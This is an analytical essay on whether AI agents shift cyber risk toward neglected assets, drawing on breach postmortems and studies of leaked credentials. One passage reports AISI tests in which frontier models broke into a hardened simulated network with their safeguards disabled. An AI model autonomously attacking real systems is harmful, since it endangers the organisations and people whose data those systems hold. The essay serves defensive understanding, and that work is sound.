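# Legacy infrastructure and technical debt as the weak point against capable AI agents

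## The claim that agents shift risk to neglected systems

Legacy infrastructure is the older equipment and software that an organisation still depends on, and technical debt is, roughly, the upkeep it has put off. Security specialists have warned about both for years. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises British organisations on computer security, gave a newer reason for concern in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a blog post about attackers who use AI agents. An agent is an AI model that plans and acts through software tools over many steps with little human direction. According to the post, attackers using AI can find in minutes "a forgotten key or an unprotected API" that might once have gone unnoticed for years. (A key is a string of characters that grants access to an account or a program; an API is an interface through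 which programs exchange data.) Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the post and notes that the agency had seen such attacks increase since September.

The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had made a broader version of the point three weeks earlier. He expected more incidents because attackers could now exploit at scale "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long", not because AI had produced new ways to attack. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) also reports his view that organisations had for decades got away with "doing tech on the cheap" by running outdated systems and delaying upgrades to save money.

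Tolerating a weakness is a different failing from forgetting one. A finance director who declines to replace an outdated server has made a budget decision, but nobody chose to leave the forgotten key in place, and more funding won't help until somebody notices it exists.

### Technical debt and the terms around it

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the debt metaphor in 1992. His team was writing financial software and learning about the subject as it went. In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, he recalls telling his boss that if the program stopped matching what the team now understood, the mismatch would slow all later work, much as interest drains a borrower. He never meant the metaphor to excuse bad code, but releasing early was a sensible loan because the team learned from it, provided that they later rewrote the program to reflect what they had learned.

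*Managing Technical Debt* extends the idea of technical debt from first-time code to shortcuts of many kinds, and O'Reilly's *On Exactitude in Technical Debt* observes that in everyday use the phrase has become a synonym for poor code and poor practice. In *Security Debt*, Geer and Wysopal (2013) pointed out that vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use) are unlike ordinary bugs because enemies, rather than accidents, set them off. They asked readers to picture their vulnerabilities as a debt note in the hands of "someone who is out to get you", who can call it in at the worst possible moment. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, now counts unpatched flaws, outdated systems and underfunded security programmes as security debt. The term covers so much that it has become vague, and *Vulnerability Patching Across Software Products and Software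 Components* (2025) concedes that it is not well defined. The NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* also uses the older term broadly, applying "decades of technical debt" to flaws that software makers are only now fixing.

In Cunningham's metaphor, the interest on technical debt is slower work, which programmers notice every week, but a forgotten server may cause an organisation no trouble until an intruder arrives. Geer and Wysopal wrote that rolling over a low-interest debt is pleasant until "there is a rate shock". The claim that AI agents shift risk to neglected systems is, in effect, that this shock has come.

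Technical debt needs a narrower definition than ISACA's security debt to be useful in testing that claim. The table defines it and the related terms.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Technical debt | Work put off when a system was built or maintained, which makes later change or repair more costly |
| Legacy system | A system still in use whose technology is outdated and hard to maintain or replace |
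| Unsupported system | A product whose maker no longer issues security updates (also "end-of-life") |
| Asset | Anything an organisation runs or owns that someone could attack, such as a server, domain, account, key or interface |
| Neglected asset | An asset with no active owner, whatever its age |
| Forgotten endpoint | A reachable server, web page or programming interface that its owner no longer tracks |
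| Stale credential | A password, key, token or account that still works after its purpose has ended |
| Undocumented path | A working connection or permission between systems that no current record shows |
| Attack surface | All the points at which an outsider could try to enter or affect a system |
| Enumeration | Systematically listing the machines, services, accounts and interfaces that an outsider or insider can reach |
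| Known vulnerability | A published flaw, usually with a fix |
| Zero-day | A flaw with no fix available when an attacker first uses it |
| Asset hygiene | The routine of knowing, updating, restricting and retiring assets and credentials |

### Old, unsupported, unowned, undocumented

People who discuss legacy risk tend to conflate four properties: age, lack of support, lack of an owner and lack of documentation. These properties often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

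The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, dates from 1991, but it has active maintainers and public documentation. By Horne's count, the project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month of autumn 2026.

An example of a merely unsupported system would be a clinic's three-year-old network device whose maker has gone out of business. The clinic's technicians know where the device is, have written down what it connects to and have money set aside for a replacement, but it will get no more security fixes.

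An unowned system can be in excellent condition. Suppose an engineer set up a database last year on current software that updates itself, entered it in the company's inventory, and then resigned. The inventory still lists the engineer's name, so if the database sends an alert, nobody will read it.

The breach of Beacon, whose software holds supporter records for more than 1,500 charities and other customers, comes closest to isolating the risk of undocumented access, because the product was current, supported and owned by an active company. *One leaked key emptied a charity CRM* (Heaton, 2026) reports Beacon's most likely explanation, which is that files it published on the open web contained a key to its cloud storage. The key would have opened a path from a public web page to the customer database, and presumably no record at Beacon showed that path. In July 2026 an intruder had access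 for about an hour and 27 minutes, long enough to copy everything. Encrypting the stored data did not help, because the cloud service decrypts data for anyone who presents a valid key.

So a policy of replacing everything over ten years old would have done nothing for Beacon, and would have thrown out Linux.

### How organisations lose track of what they own

Organizations lose track of assets in ordinary ways. A company buys a competitor and inherits its network, and within a year or two the people who understood that network have left. A team sets up a test server for a six-week pilot, loads it with real customer data to make the trial realistic, and leaves it running when the trial ends. An administrator resigns, and nobody disables the accounts and keys created under that name because a nightly job may depend on them. A migration to a new system gets nine-tenths of the way, and the old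 system stays on for the last few customers after the project's budget ends on launch day.

ISACA adds another route, shadow IT, in which staff adopt tools outside the approved channels, so the security team never has a record of them.

A lopsided incentive is behind most of these cases. Somebody has a deadline for creating an asset, but retiring it is rarely anyone's job. Whoever switches off an old server risks breaking something that matters and getting the blame, while leaving it on costs a few pounds a month.

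### The argument in five premises

The case that agents shift risk towards such assets runs as follows.

1. Organisations hold many neglected weaknesses.
2. Inattention has protected those weaknesses, because attackers had better uses for their time.
3. Agents make attention cheap.
4. Well-kept systems do not weaken as fast.
5. Owners cannot clear the stock before attackers get to it.

The easiest of these claims to support is that a large stock exists. *The AWS key you leaked years ago probably still works* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Truffle Security, a company that hunts for exposed credentials, searched the public internet for leaked access keys to Amazon's cloud service and found 64,000. Of those the company could fully verify, 88% still worked, and the median leaked key was about five years old. *Researchers 'god-tier' flaws and leaked credentials in UK government's open source codebases*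 (Kobie, 2026) reports similar finds in UK government code by the security firm ControlPlane. A leaked key that works is not always neglected, since its owner may use it every day without knowing about the leak. Still, a key that has been public for five years has had little attention from anyone responsible for it.

Protection by inattention is harder to observe, because the evidence for it is attacks that did not happen. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that analysing a program, then building and testing an attack on it, costs about the same however many people use the program. If that work costs $50,000, it comes to five cents a target for a program with a million installations and $5,000 a target for one with ten. Attackers therefore concentrated on popular software and left little-used programs alone. Inattention protected obscure and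 unattractive systems, but it did little for popular products that had not been updated. The NCSC's annual report describes even state-linked hackers getting in through internet-facing applications whose owners had not installed available patches, so many badly maintained systems were under attack well before agents arrived.

The NCSC says the new attack tools are fast, search exhaustively, learn instantly from failure and cost little to run, but give the typical attacker no new capability. This fits the claim about neglected systems, which requires only that attackers search more, not that they search more skilfully. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) gives the example of a large batch of stolen credentials appearing online. The need for human supervision limits how many of those openings attackers can pursue at once, and handing control of the attacks to an AI system removes that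 limit. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) concludes that automated campaigns can therefore sweep in small firms that are not valuable enough to single out. The NCSC also finds the present tools noisy and easy to detect, but this helps defenders only on systems they monitor, which excludes servers they have forgotten.

The NCSC itself says that well-kept systems hold up better. In its view, AI has not made established security controls obsolete, and good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. *Why 'building strong foundations' has never mattered more* (2026) calls the fundamentals the best way to repel many of today's commodity attacks. Maintainers can run the same cheap searches on their own software and ship repairs, but those repairs reach only the systems that somebody updates. Geer and Wysopal noticed something similar in 2013. They found that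 new code is full of vulnerabilities, but a maker who replaces it often enough can keep ahead of attackers. However, evidence about the commodity attacks of 2026 does not settle what the best models could do to a careful organisation.

The last premise concerns the race between finding flaws and fixing them. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) divides the cost of dealing with software flaws into generating candidate reports, validating them, establishing their impact, preparing fixes, and reviewing and shipping those fixes. AI has most clearly cut the cost of generating reports, while the later steps still depend on scarce human reviewers. If generating reports makes up a fifth of the total cost, making it free saves only that fifth, and many poor reports can raise the cost of the other steps. The model concerns flaws in code and applies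 only partly to neglected assets. Somebody may need weeks to establish that nothing depends on a stale key, but cancelling it then takes minutes.

The NCSC expects the "structural advantage" to stay with defenders, because they own the environment and can change and monitor it. That advantage is smallest for neglected assets, since owners cannot monitor machines they do not know they have. David Chismon, one of the agency's chief technology officers, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

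### A weak conclusion and a strong one

"Risk shifting to neglected systems" can mean either that the absolute risk to those systems rises (the weak claim) or that their share of all risk rises (the strong claim).

Suppose a country suffers 100 equally damaging breaches in a year, 40 of them through neglected assets. The next year, after agents spread, it suffers 200. If 80 of those come through neglected assets, the danger to those assets has doubled, but their share of breaches is still 40%. If 130 do, their share has risen to 65%.

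Only the strong conclusion needs a premise about well-kept systems, which is that they hold up better than neglected ones. Otherwise risk has risen everywhere and has not shifted. The NCSC's line about forgotten keys supports only the weak conclusion, because it doesn't compare them with anything else an attacker might try. If only the weak conclusion holds, neglected assets deserve more security money along with everything else, whereas the strong one would justify moving money to them from other uses.

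### The rival view

The main rival view is that capable agents endanger well-kept systems just as much. The best evidence for it came on 1 December 2026 from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had built a cyber range, a simulated network for practising or measuring attacks, with stronger security controls than an earlier range and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. AISI had reported the first model to get through its small, weakly defended network in April, so the extra controls held off frontier models for less than eight months. The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, whose summary states that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus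 for all organisations".

The conditions favoured the models. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

Attackers who are short of time or money will prefer a key they can find in minutes to a long attack, which is one defence of the strong conclusion. But GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost an estimated $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). At that price, an attacker saves very little by choosing a neglected target, and one who is after a particular organisation has no reason to prefer it. If good upkeep still makes a large difference, much of that difference may have to come from people who notice an intrusion and interrupt it. Like a forgotten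 server, Zero Energy had no such people.

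## Forgotten endpoints and unsupported systems

Leaked keys are the easiest neglected weakness to count. For machines and interfaces, the most detailed evidence comes from postmortems, the investigations that follow a breach. Four of them cover the breaches at TalkTalk in 2015, Equifax in 2017, Optus in 2022 and the British Library in 2023. The four organisations, all cited as warnings about legacy technology, differed in how much they knew about the asset the attackers entered through, so different measures would have helped them.

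### TalkTalk: pages nobody knew about

In 2009 the British telecoms company TalkTalk bought the UK operations of Tiscali, another internet provider, including three web pages connected to a customer database. In October 2015 an attacker used those pages to reach the personal details of 156,959 customers, including bank account numbers for 15,656 of them, according to *TalkTalk cyber attack*, a chronology by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK privacy regulator.

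The attacker used SQL injection, which uses a web page to pass unauthorized instructions to the database behind it. Programmers had known how to block the technique for more than ten years. A bug in the database software then let the attacker bypass its access restrictions. A fix had been available for over three and a half years.

TalkTalk had never properly scanned the network it inherited. *TalkTalk gets record 400000 fine for failing to prevent October 2015 attack* (2016) reports the regulator's finding that the company did not know the pages existed or that they led to customer data. It also did not know that its database software was outdated and no longer supported by its maker. The software therefore went unpatched because nobody at TalkTalk knew it needed patching, not because anyone had weighed the cost and put it off.

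The regulator fined TalkTalk £400,000, the largest penalty it had imposed up to that time, partly because the company should have known about the pages. That seems fair, since TalkTalk could have asked what it was getting at the time of the purchase and then had six more years to look. It also missed two earlier SQL injection attacks, on 17 July 2015 and in early September, because it wasn't monitoring the pages. Staff caught the October attack only after colleagues reported that the network was running slowly. TalkTalk could easily have missed other attacks, so it is hard to say whether anyone broke in before July.

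### Optus: a repair that missed the second copy

Australia's communications regulator, ACMA, sued the telecoms company Optus over a breach that ran from 17 to 20 September 2022. The case concerns an API that Optus built to let customers see their own information through a subdomain, a separately named part of its website. TechRepublic's *Optus and Medibank Data Breach Cases Allege Cyber Security Failures* reports that the intruder exposed the data of 9.5 million current and former customers.

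The regulator's account starts with a code change that Optus released in September 2018, which mistakenly weakened the check on who could use the API. The main website and the subdomain both went onto the public internet in June 2020 with the mistake in place. Optus noticed it in August 2021 and fixed the main site, but iTnews' *Optus breach allegedly enabled by access control coding error* reports that the company did not find or fix the same mistake on the subdomain, which by then had no use. Optus took the API offline on 21 September 2022, the day after the breach ended.

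On those dates the faulty API was open to the internet for about 27 months, and for the last 13 of them Optus had found and understood the same mistake elsewhere. *Optus breach occurred due to a coding error alleges ACMA* quotes the regulator's complaint that the company left the domain running "despite the lack of any need for it". The regulator lists three missed chances to catch the problem: the original code review, the move onto the internet and the repair of the main site. The third looks the least excusable, because the engineers who made that repair already had the security knowledge they needed and only had to find out where else the same code was running.

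These are allegations, and Optus said it would defend the case. The company accepts that an old coding error let the intruder in, but it calls the flaw "previously unknown" and says a determined criminal imitated ordinary customers and switched among tens of thousands of internet addresses to avoid detection. The regulator maintains that the attack was not highly sophisticated. Both could be right about different stages of the attack, because hiding the theft of millions of records may take more effort than finding an unguarded API.

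Australia's privacy regulator brought a second case in August 2025, alleging that from October 2019 onwards Optus failed to take reasonable steps to protect personal information (Pollock, 2025, *OAIC takes Optus to court over 2022 data breach*). The regulator alleges a separate breach of the law for each of the 9.5 million people affected (Insurance Journal, 2025).

### Equifax: a known system without an owner

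Equifax, the American credit reporting company, was replacing the 1970s application behind the online portal people used to dispute errors in their credit reports. Staff had not forgotten the portal, and some of the application's original developers still worked at the company.

On 7 March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, a free toolkit for building web applications, disclosed a serious flaw in it. The US government's computer emergency team sent Equifax an alert the next day. On 9 March Equifax's security team emailed staff, asking them to patch any affected application within 48 hours. The portal was one of the affected applications, but Equifax did not patch it.

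Intruders reached the portal before the 48 hours were up. They were scanning for the flaw and found it two days after the government alert, according to *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. They confirmed that they could run commands but took nothing. On 13 May attackers returned and began searching for data. They found unencrypted usernames and passwords and used them to get from the portal's three databases into 48 unrelated ones. They ran about 9,000 queries and copied records on at least 145.5 million people.

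Several controls had to fail for this to happen:

- The internal warning went to an out-of-date mailing list, and the people responsible for the patch never received it.
- A scan of the network a week after the disclosure did not detect the flaw on the portal.
- Equifax had not walled off its databases from one another.
- A device that should have inspected encrypted traffic could not do so, because a digital certificate it relied on had expired.

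An administrator replaced the certificate on 29 July and soon saw signs of an intrusion. Equifax shut the portal the next day, 145 days after the flaw was disclosed. Investigators disagree about how long the device had failed to inspect encrypted traffic. GAO gives about ten months. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) gives 19 months and adds that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire. GAO relied on Equifax's account and its consultant's documents, and did not test the company's security itself.

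Equifax's policy gave each application a business owner, a system owner and an application owner, and made the system owner responsible for patching. When congressional investigators asked Graeme Payne, a former senior vice president, who held those roles for the unpatched portal, he said he didn't believe the company had ever explicitly designated anyone, then offered his best guess at some names. Surfing Complexity's *The Equifax breach report* (2018) reproduces the exchange.

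By the definition used here, that made the portal a neglected asset, even though it was busy and many people knew about it. Equifax needed a list of the software components inside each application, so that someone could search it for Struts, with a person's name against each entry. A list of machines alone would not have been enough. The portal's age made matters worse. IT World Canada's *Congress report* quotes the committee's finding that the company's legacy technology was "difficult to scan, patch, and modify".

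### The British Library: a risk on record

In October 2023 a ransomware gang copied about 600 gigabytes of files from the British Library and destroyed many of its servers. The library published its own review, *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack*, in March 2024.

The earliest intrusion investigators could find was on a remote-access server. The library had installed it in February 2020 for outside contractors and its own IT administrators, to replace an older system it considered insecure. The server did not require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity on top of a password. The library had introduced that protection for email and other online tools in 2020, but left out logins to its internal network because of cost, practicality and disruption to other projects. Staff raised the gap as a risk at the time. Investigators could not tell exactly how the gang got in because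 the servers had been destroyed, but compromised login details are the most likely explanation, according to the review.

The weak point was a server less than four years old, which the library had chosen, knew about and used. The library's legacy systems probably did more to worsen the effects of the breach than to make it likely. Its old, complicated network gave the intruders wider access than a modern design would have, and the library could not restore many of its ageing applications because they would not run on secure modern infrastructure.

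### What an inventory would have changed

| Case | What the organisation neglected | Who should have known | How long it lay open | Main control that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TalkTalk, 2015 | Three inherited web pages and an outdated database | Whoever took over Tiscali's network | About six years under TalkTalk | Scanning of acquired systems |
| Optus, 2022 (alleged) | A dormant API on a subdomain | The engineers who repaired the main site | About 27 months | Access check, and retirement of unused interfaces |
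| Equifax, 2017 | A patch on a busy portal | Owners whom the company never designated | 145 days from disclosure of the flaw | Patching, then traffic inspection |
| British Library, 2023 | Multi-factor authentication on a remote access server | Managers, who did know | About three years and eight months | Login protection |

A complete and accurate list of its internet-facing machines and interfaces, supplied a year before each organisation's breach, would have helped TalkTalk the most. TalkTalk would have seen three pages with no purpose and could have deleted them that week. Optus would have received its list in September 2021, just after repairing the main site, and the subdomain would have been on it. Equifax would have learned nothing from an entry for its dispute portal unless the list also covered software components and owners. The British Library would have learned nothing new about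 its server, which it had bought and whose weakness it had already recorded.

In cases like TalkTalk's, the organisation therefore needs an inventory before it can fix the problem. An inventory helps much less when the organisation knows about the asset and has left it alone. Equifax needed to make somebody responsible, and the library needed to spend money and accept some disruption. Four cases are far too few to tell which kind of failure is more common.

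The Equifax and Optus breaches offer mixed support for the idea that inattention protects neglected systems. Equifax's portal had the same flaw as many other websites, and intruders found it within days in 2017, without AI agents. Optus's mistake was in its own code, so a scan for published flaws would have missed it, and the API was apparently on the open internet for more than two years before anyone exploited it. If easier searching makes a large difference anywhere, it should be for flaws like the one at Optus.

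### How large the stock is

Britain has tried harder than most countries to count its government's legacy technology. The *State of digital government review*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in January 2025, estimated that 28% of central government systems were legacy in 2024, up from 26% a year earlier. The government's definition covers any system that has reached the end of its life, no longer has its supplier's support, cannot be updated, is no longer cost-effective or carries more risk than its owner will accept. This is broader than "unsupported", since a system that still receives every security patch could qualify because it costs too much to run.

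The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, said in the same month that departments had reported at least 228 legacy systems as of March 2024 and had put 63 of them in the highest risk category. About half of the 228 had no fully funded repair plan. The true total may be higher. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded in May 2025 that the responsible department did not know how many legacy systems the government had.

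In July 2025 the US federal auditors who had examined the Equifax breach identified 11 government systems as most in need of modernisation. Four had unsupported hardware or software, and seven had known security vulnerabilities. The auditors deliberately chose the worst cases, so these figures can't be generalised to the average federal system.

The Federal Aviation Administration assessed all 138 of its air traffic control systems in 2023 and rated 51 unsustainable and another 54 potentially unsustainable, the same auditors reported in September 2024. The agency was judging whether it could keep the equipment working, based on factors such as spare parts and funding. An unsustainable radar is a serious problem, but an outsider can't necessarily reach it over the internet.

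Researchers scan the internet to learn which systems outsiders can reach. In late November 2023, the security researcher Yutaka Sejiyama counted 30,635 internet-facing servers running versions of Microsoft's Exchange email software that no longer received security updates. At about the same time, the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation found nearly 20,000. Sejiyama's count was about 50% higher. Since competent counts of one well-known product can differ this much, any estimate covering every kind of unsupported device should have a wide margin of error.

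Of the servers in Sejiyama's total, 26,298 (86%) ran the 2013 version, which had lost support only that April. Many of those probably had an administrator who was behind on a planned upgrade. Scans can identify old software but not whether anyone is maintaining it.

None of these figures measures neglected assets. Government counts include only the systems that departments know about and report, so they would have missed TalkTalk's pages. Internet scans detect products with recognisable version numbers, so they would probably have missed the Optus API, where the flaw was in the company's own code. The evidence supports the claim that organisations run a great many outdated systems, but how many of their systems are forgotten is largely guesswork.

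### Why postmortems cannot settle the matter

Finding neglect in four postmortems doesn't show that neglect causes breaches, because nobody writes postmortems of neglected systems that weren't breached.

Breach postmortems alone can't show whether forgotten servers are linked to a higher risk of a breach. That depends on how many companies without a breach also have forgotten servers, and nobody has that number. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, 50 suffer a breach in a given year, and investigators find a forgotten server at 45 of the 50. If 900 of the 1,000 companies have a forgotten server, the breach rate is 5% both for them and for the other 100, so forgotten servers make no difference. If only 300 have one, their breach rate is 15%, about 21 times the 0.7% rate for the rest. The 50 postmortems would read the same in both cases.

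Postmortems contain more than this tally because they trace the intruder's route. TalkTalk's attacker went through the inherited pages, and deleting them would have stopped that attack. Whether it would have spared the company a breach depends on who was attacking. Someone searching the whole internet for one flaw, as Equifax's first intruders may have been, moves on when a site doesn't have it, while someone who wants a particular company's data looks for another way in.

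Hindsight distorts the record as well. The House committee called the Equifax breach "entirely preventable" and listed the failings that led to it. Surfing Complexity, a blog about how complex systems fail, objects that the list reads like a criminal charge and never explains how sensible people had arrived at those failings. The old application was hard to change, a project to bring it up to a payment industry security standard had fallen behind, and the company already wanted to replace it. "Good luck finding a successful company that doesn't face similar issues", the blog's author writes. This is a selection problem, because if most healthy companies have the same faults, the faults can't by themselves explain why Equifax had the breach.

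Published cases could also understate how common breaches through neglected assets are, because intrusions through forgotten, unmonitored machines are less likely to be discovered and written up in a postmortem. Two earlier attacks on TalkTalk are on record only because a third brought in investigators.

A better test compares organisations that had breaches with organisations that did not. Yang Liu and colleagues tried this in *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015). They trained a statistical model on 258 externally visible measurements of organisations' networks to predict which organisations would later have a publicly reported security incident. It correctly flagged 90% of those that did and wrongly flagged 10% of those that did not. Some of the measurements were signs of poor upkeep, such as misconfigured servers. Others recorded spam and scanning coming out of the network, which could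 mean that intruders were already inside. An organisation that misconfigures its servers may well be careless about passwords and staff training too. So poor upkeep may help to predict a breach, but Liu's team could not say how much of the risk came from the neglected machines themselves rather than from carelessness elsewhere in the organisation.

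## Stale credentials and undocumented paths

*Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* used measurements taken from outside each organisation's network, and no outside scan can show that a former employee's password still works. Counts of outdated technology therefore miss most stale credentials. Credentials of all kinds are a common way in. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that identity compromise lay behind 83% of compromises in the second half of 2025. That figure also includes cases where criminals tricked people over the telephone, and Google sells cloud security, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much damage old keys do.

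### How a credential differs from a flaw

An attacker with a stolen password can get in without exploiting a software flaw, because the program is working as intended when it accepts a correct password. The log shows an ordinary login, so a defender has to notice something odd, such as the hour or country of the login or the files the attacker opens.

Fixing a leaked password also differs from fixing a software flaw. The maker of a flawed program can send one patch to every customer, and scanners can look for machines still running the old version. A leaked password belongs to one organisation, and nobody publishes a bulletin about it. Updating the software doesn't disable the password, and only its owner or the service that issued it can cancel it.

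### Colonial Pipeline: an old way in

On 7 May 2021 an employee of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast, found a ransom note on a company computer. The criminals had first logged in at least eight days earlier. Carmakal (2021), whose firm, Mandiant, investigated the attack, says in *Prepared Statement* that they used an employee's username and password on an old profile for the company's virtual private network (VPN), which staff use to connect from outside.

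Colonial Pipeline's chief executive, Joseph Blount, told the Senate that the old profile "was not intended to be in use" (Blount (2021), in *Testimony of Joseph Blount*). Colonial normally required a one-time code for remote access, but this profile required only a password. Blount called the password complicated and "not a Colonial123 type of password" (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Portman Presses President and CEO of Colonial Pipeline on Gaps in Cybersecurity*).

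The password's complexity was little help, because it made the password hard to guess but no harder to copy. TechTarget's *Compromised Colonial Pipeline password was reused* reports Carmakal's testimony that the employee had used the same password on another website, and that nobody believed the login was still active. Investigators did not know how the criminals got the username.

Colonial itself shut down all 5,500 miles of its pipeline and began restarting it five days later. The ransomware had hit the company's office systems, and managers wanted to keep it from reaching the network that runs the pipeline. Blount explained that they did not yet know where the attack had started or how far it had gone.

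### Snowflake: old passwords on working accounts

In 2024 criminals stole data from customers of Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses other firms' data in the cloud. They used customers' passwords, so they did not need to break into Snowflake's own systems. Most of the passwords came from earlier infections with infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved logins from a computer. Some had been stolen in November 2020 and still worked, according to TechRepublic's *Snowflake Users Targeted for Data Theft and Extortion*. The first known activity in the campaign was on 14 April 2024, so these passwords had gone unchanged for more than three years after the theft.

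About 165 Snowflake customers were potentially exposed, according to Duo, which sells login security. Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree* names Santander and Ticketmaster among the victims. Most of the accounts the criminals got into lacked multi-factor authentication, and the affected customers had not limited logins to approved networks. Some of the infected computers belonged to contractors. Mandiant warned that one contractor's laptop could give criminals access to several organisations, often with administrator rights.

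According to TechTarget, Mandiant and Snowflake calculated that at least 79.7% of the accounts used in the campaign had "prior credential exposure". In principle, somebody could have known that criminals already had those logins.

Snowflake is a weaker example of neglect than Colonial. Customers were using many of these accounts every day, so the passwords were not stale in the sense used here. However, the customers had neglected to change them.

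### Cloudflare: four credentials out of thousands

On 18 October 2023, intruders at Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, obtained thousands of credentials belonging to Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites. Cloudflare tried to rotate all of them, which meant issuing replacements and cancelling the originals, but it missed one token and three service accounts, which are accounts that programs use to log in.

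An intruder started trying them on 14 November and got into Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug database the next day. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, set out what each of the four opened:

| Missed credential | What it opened |
|---|---|
| Token for a support tool | Remote access to the system that held the wiki and bug database |
| Service account for a planning tool | Administrator rights over the bug database |
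| Service account for the code store | Source code |
| Service account for a cloud environment | An isolated environment with no customer data |

Cloudflare had left four stolen credentials active because staff wrongly believed that they were unused. This was an odd reason to keep them, since cancelling unused credentials would have broken nothing. These were in use, which made cancelling them urgent. Staff may have assumed that unused credentials needed no action.

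The intruder viewed 120 of Cloudflare's 11,904 code repositories and copied 76 of them to a server inside the network. The company could not confirm whether the copies left the network, so it assumed they had. On 23 November the intruder added one of the service accounts to an administrators' group, and an automatic alert reached the security team two minutes later. Staff disabled the account 35 minutes after that.

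Cloudflare then rotated more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems and sent equipment from an unopened data centre back to its manufacturers for inspection. The company says its access controls kept the intruder out of everything that mattered to customers, and the security firm CrowdStrike found nothing that contradicted its account. Cloudflare sells this kind of access control, so it has a commercial interest in crediting it. Even so, the intruder did much less damage with the four credentials than would have been possible on a network where one login gives access to everything.

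### The signing key Microsoft meant to retire

When someone logs in to a cloud service, the service often issues a token, a digital pass that it signs with a secret key. Anyone who steals the key can make valid passes to other people's accounts. In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government did this with a Microsoft key from 2016. The group read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

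The most thorough account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that examined major incidents. The intruders used a signing key that Microsoft had planned to retire in March 2021. Microsoft replaced signing keys for business accounts automatically, but staff changed those for consumer accounts by hand, and infrequently. After a manual change contributed to a major outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped manual changes altogether. It had no automatic alerts to the responsible teams about the age of active keys.

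An old consumer key opened government mailboxes because a separate software flaw let Microsoft's business mail service accept authentication tokens signed with a consumer key. Together, the old key and the flaw gave the group access to practically any mailbox on the service.

Microsoft examined 46 hypotheses, but neither it nor the board could establish how or when the group got the key. If Microsoft had retired the key on schedule and stopped accepting passes signed with it, the key would have been useless by 2023, however the group obtained it. But the group might then have stolen the replacement by the same unknown route, so retiring the old key might not have prevented the intrusion.

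The State Department discovered the intrusion through an alert it had built on a mailbox-access log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium service. The alert had raised false alarms before, and the activity could have passed for normal. Customers without the log had much less chance of noticing an intruder whose credentials were accepted.

### How long leaked secrets keep working

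The longest-running measurement comes from GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets and therefore gains from alarming figures. It monitors GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that, of the secrets the company found there in 2022 and confirmed as working at the time, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% did in January 2026.

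So roughly one in twelve of the secrets that still worked stopped working within a year. At that rate, it would take nearly eight years for half of the remaining secrets to stop working. GitGuardian also reports that 66% of working secrets found in 2023 were still valid, as were 70% of those from 2024 and 77% of those from 2025. Owners who cancel a leaked secret seem mostly to do it early, although the batches from each year may differ in other ways.

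An independent study, *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026), also found exposed keys that had not been cancelled. It searched the code that about ten million websites send to visitors' browsers and confirmed 1,748 working keys for 14 services, including cloud hosting and payments. Archived copies of the sites showed that these keys had been public for 12 months on average and for as long as five years, which was as far back as the researchers looked.

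They then emailed the owners. Within two weeks, the number of exposed keys on the sites halved from 1,405 to 706, but the number of working keys fell by only about a quarter, from 1,175 to 865. Many owners had taken the key off the page without cancelling it, so anyone who had already copied it could still use it. After 172 days, 660 keys (56%) still worked. By then the number visible on the sites had risen again to 1,019, probably because owners had accidentally republished keys. Some owners may never have learned of the problem, because a delivered email can go unread.

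Most leaked keys may well no longer work, although those that do last for years. *Keys on Doormats* found 1,515 strings that looked like Amazon cloud keys, but only 283 of them (19%) worked. It attributes the rest mainly to owners who had already cancelled or replaced the keys. The more alarming survival rates come from narrower samples. GitGuardian's 64% covers only secrets that worked when the company found them, so it leaves out those whose owners had already acted. Truffle Security's 88% for leaked Amazon keys covers only those it could fully verify.

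According to GitGuardian, owners don't cancel these credentials because people copy them into build systems, software packages and several code repositories, and share them with suppliers. Replacing a credential safely means finding every copy, so doing nothing is the choice least likely to break anything this week. Owners of old servers face the same incentive, as did Microsoft after its outage.

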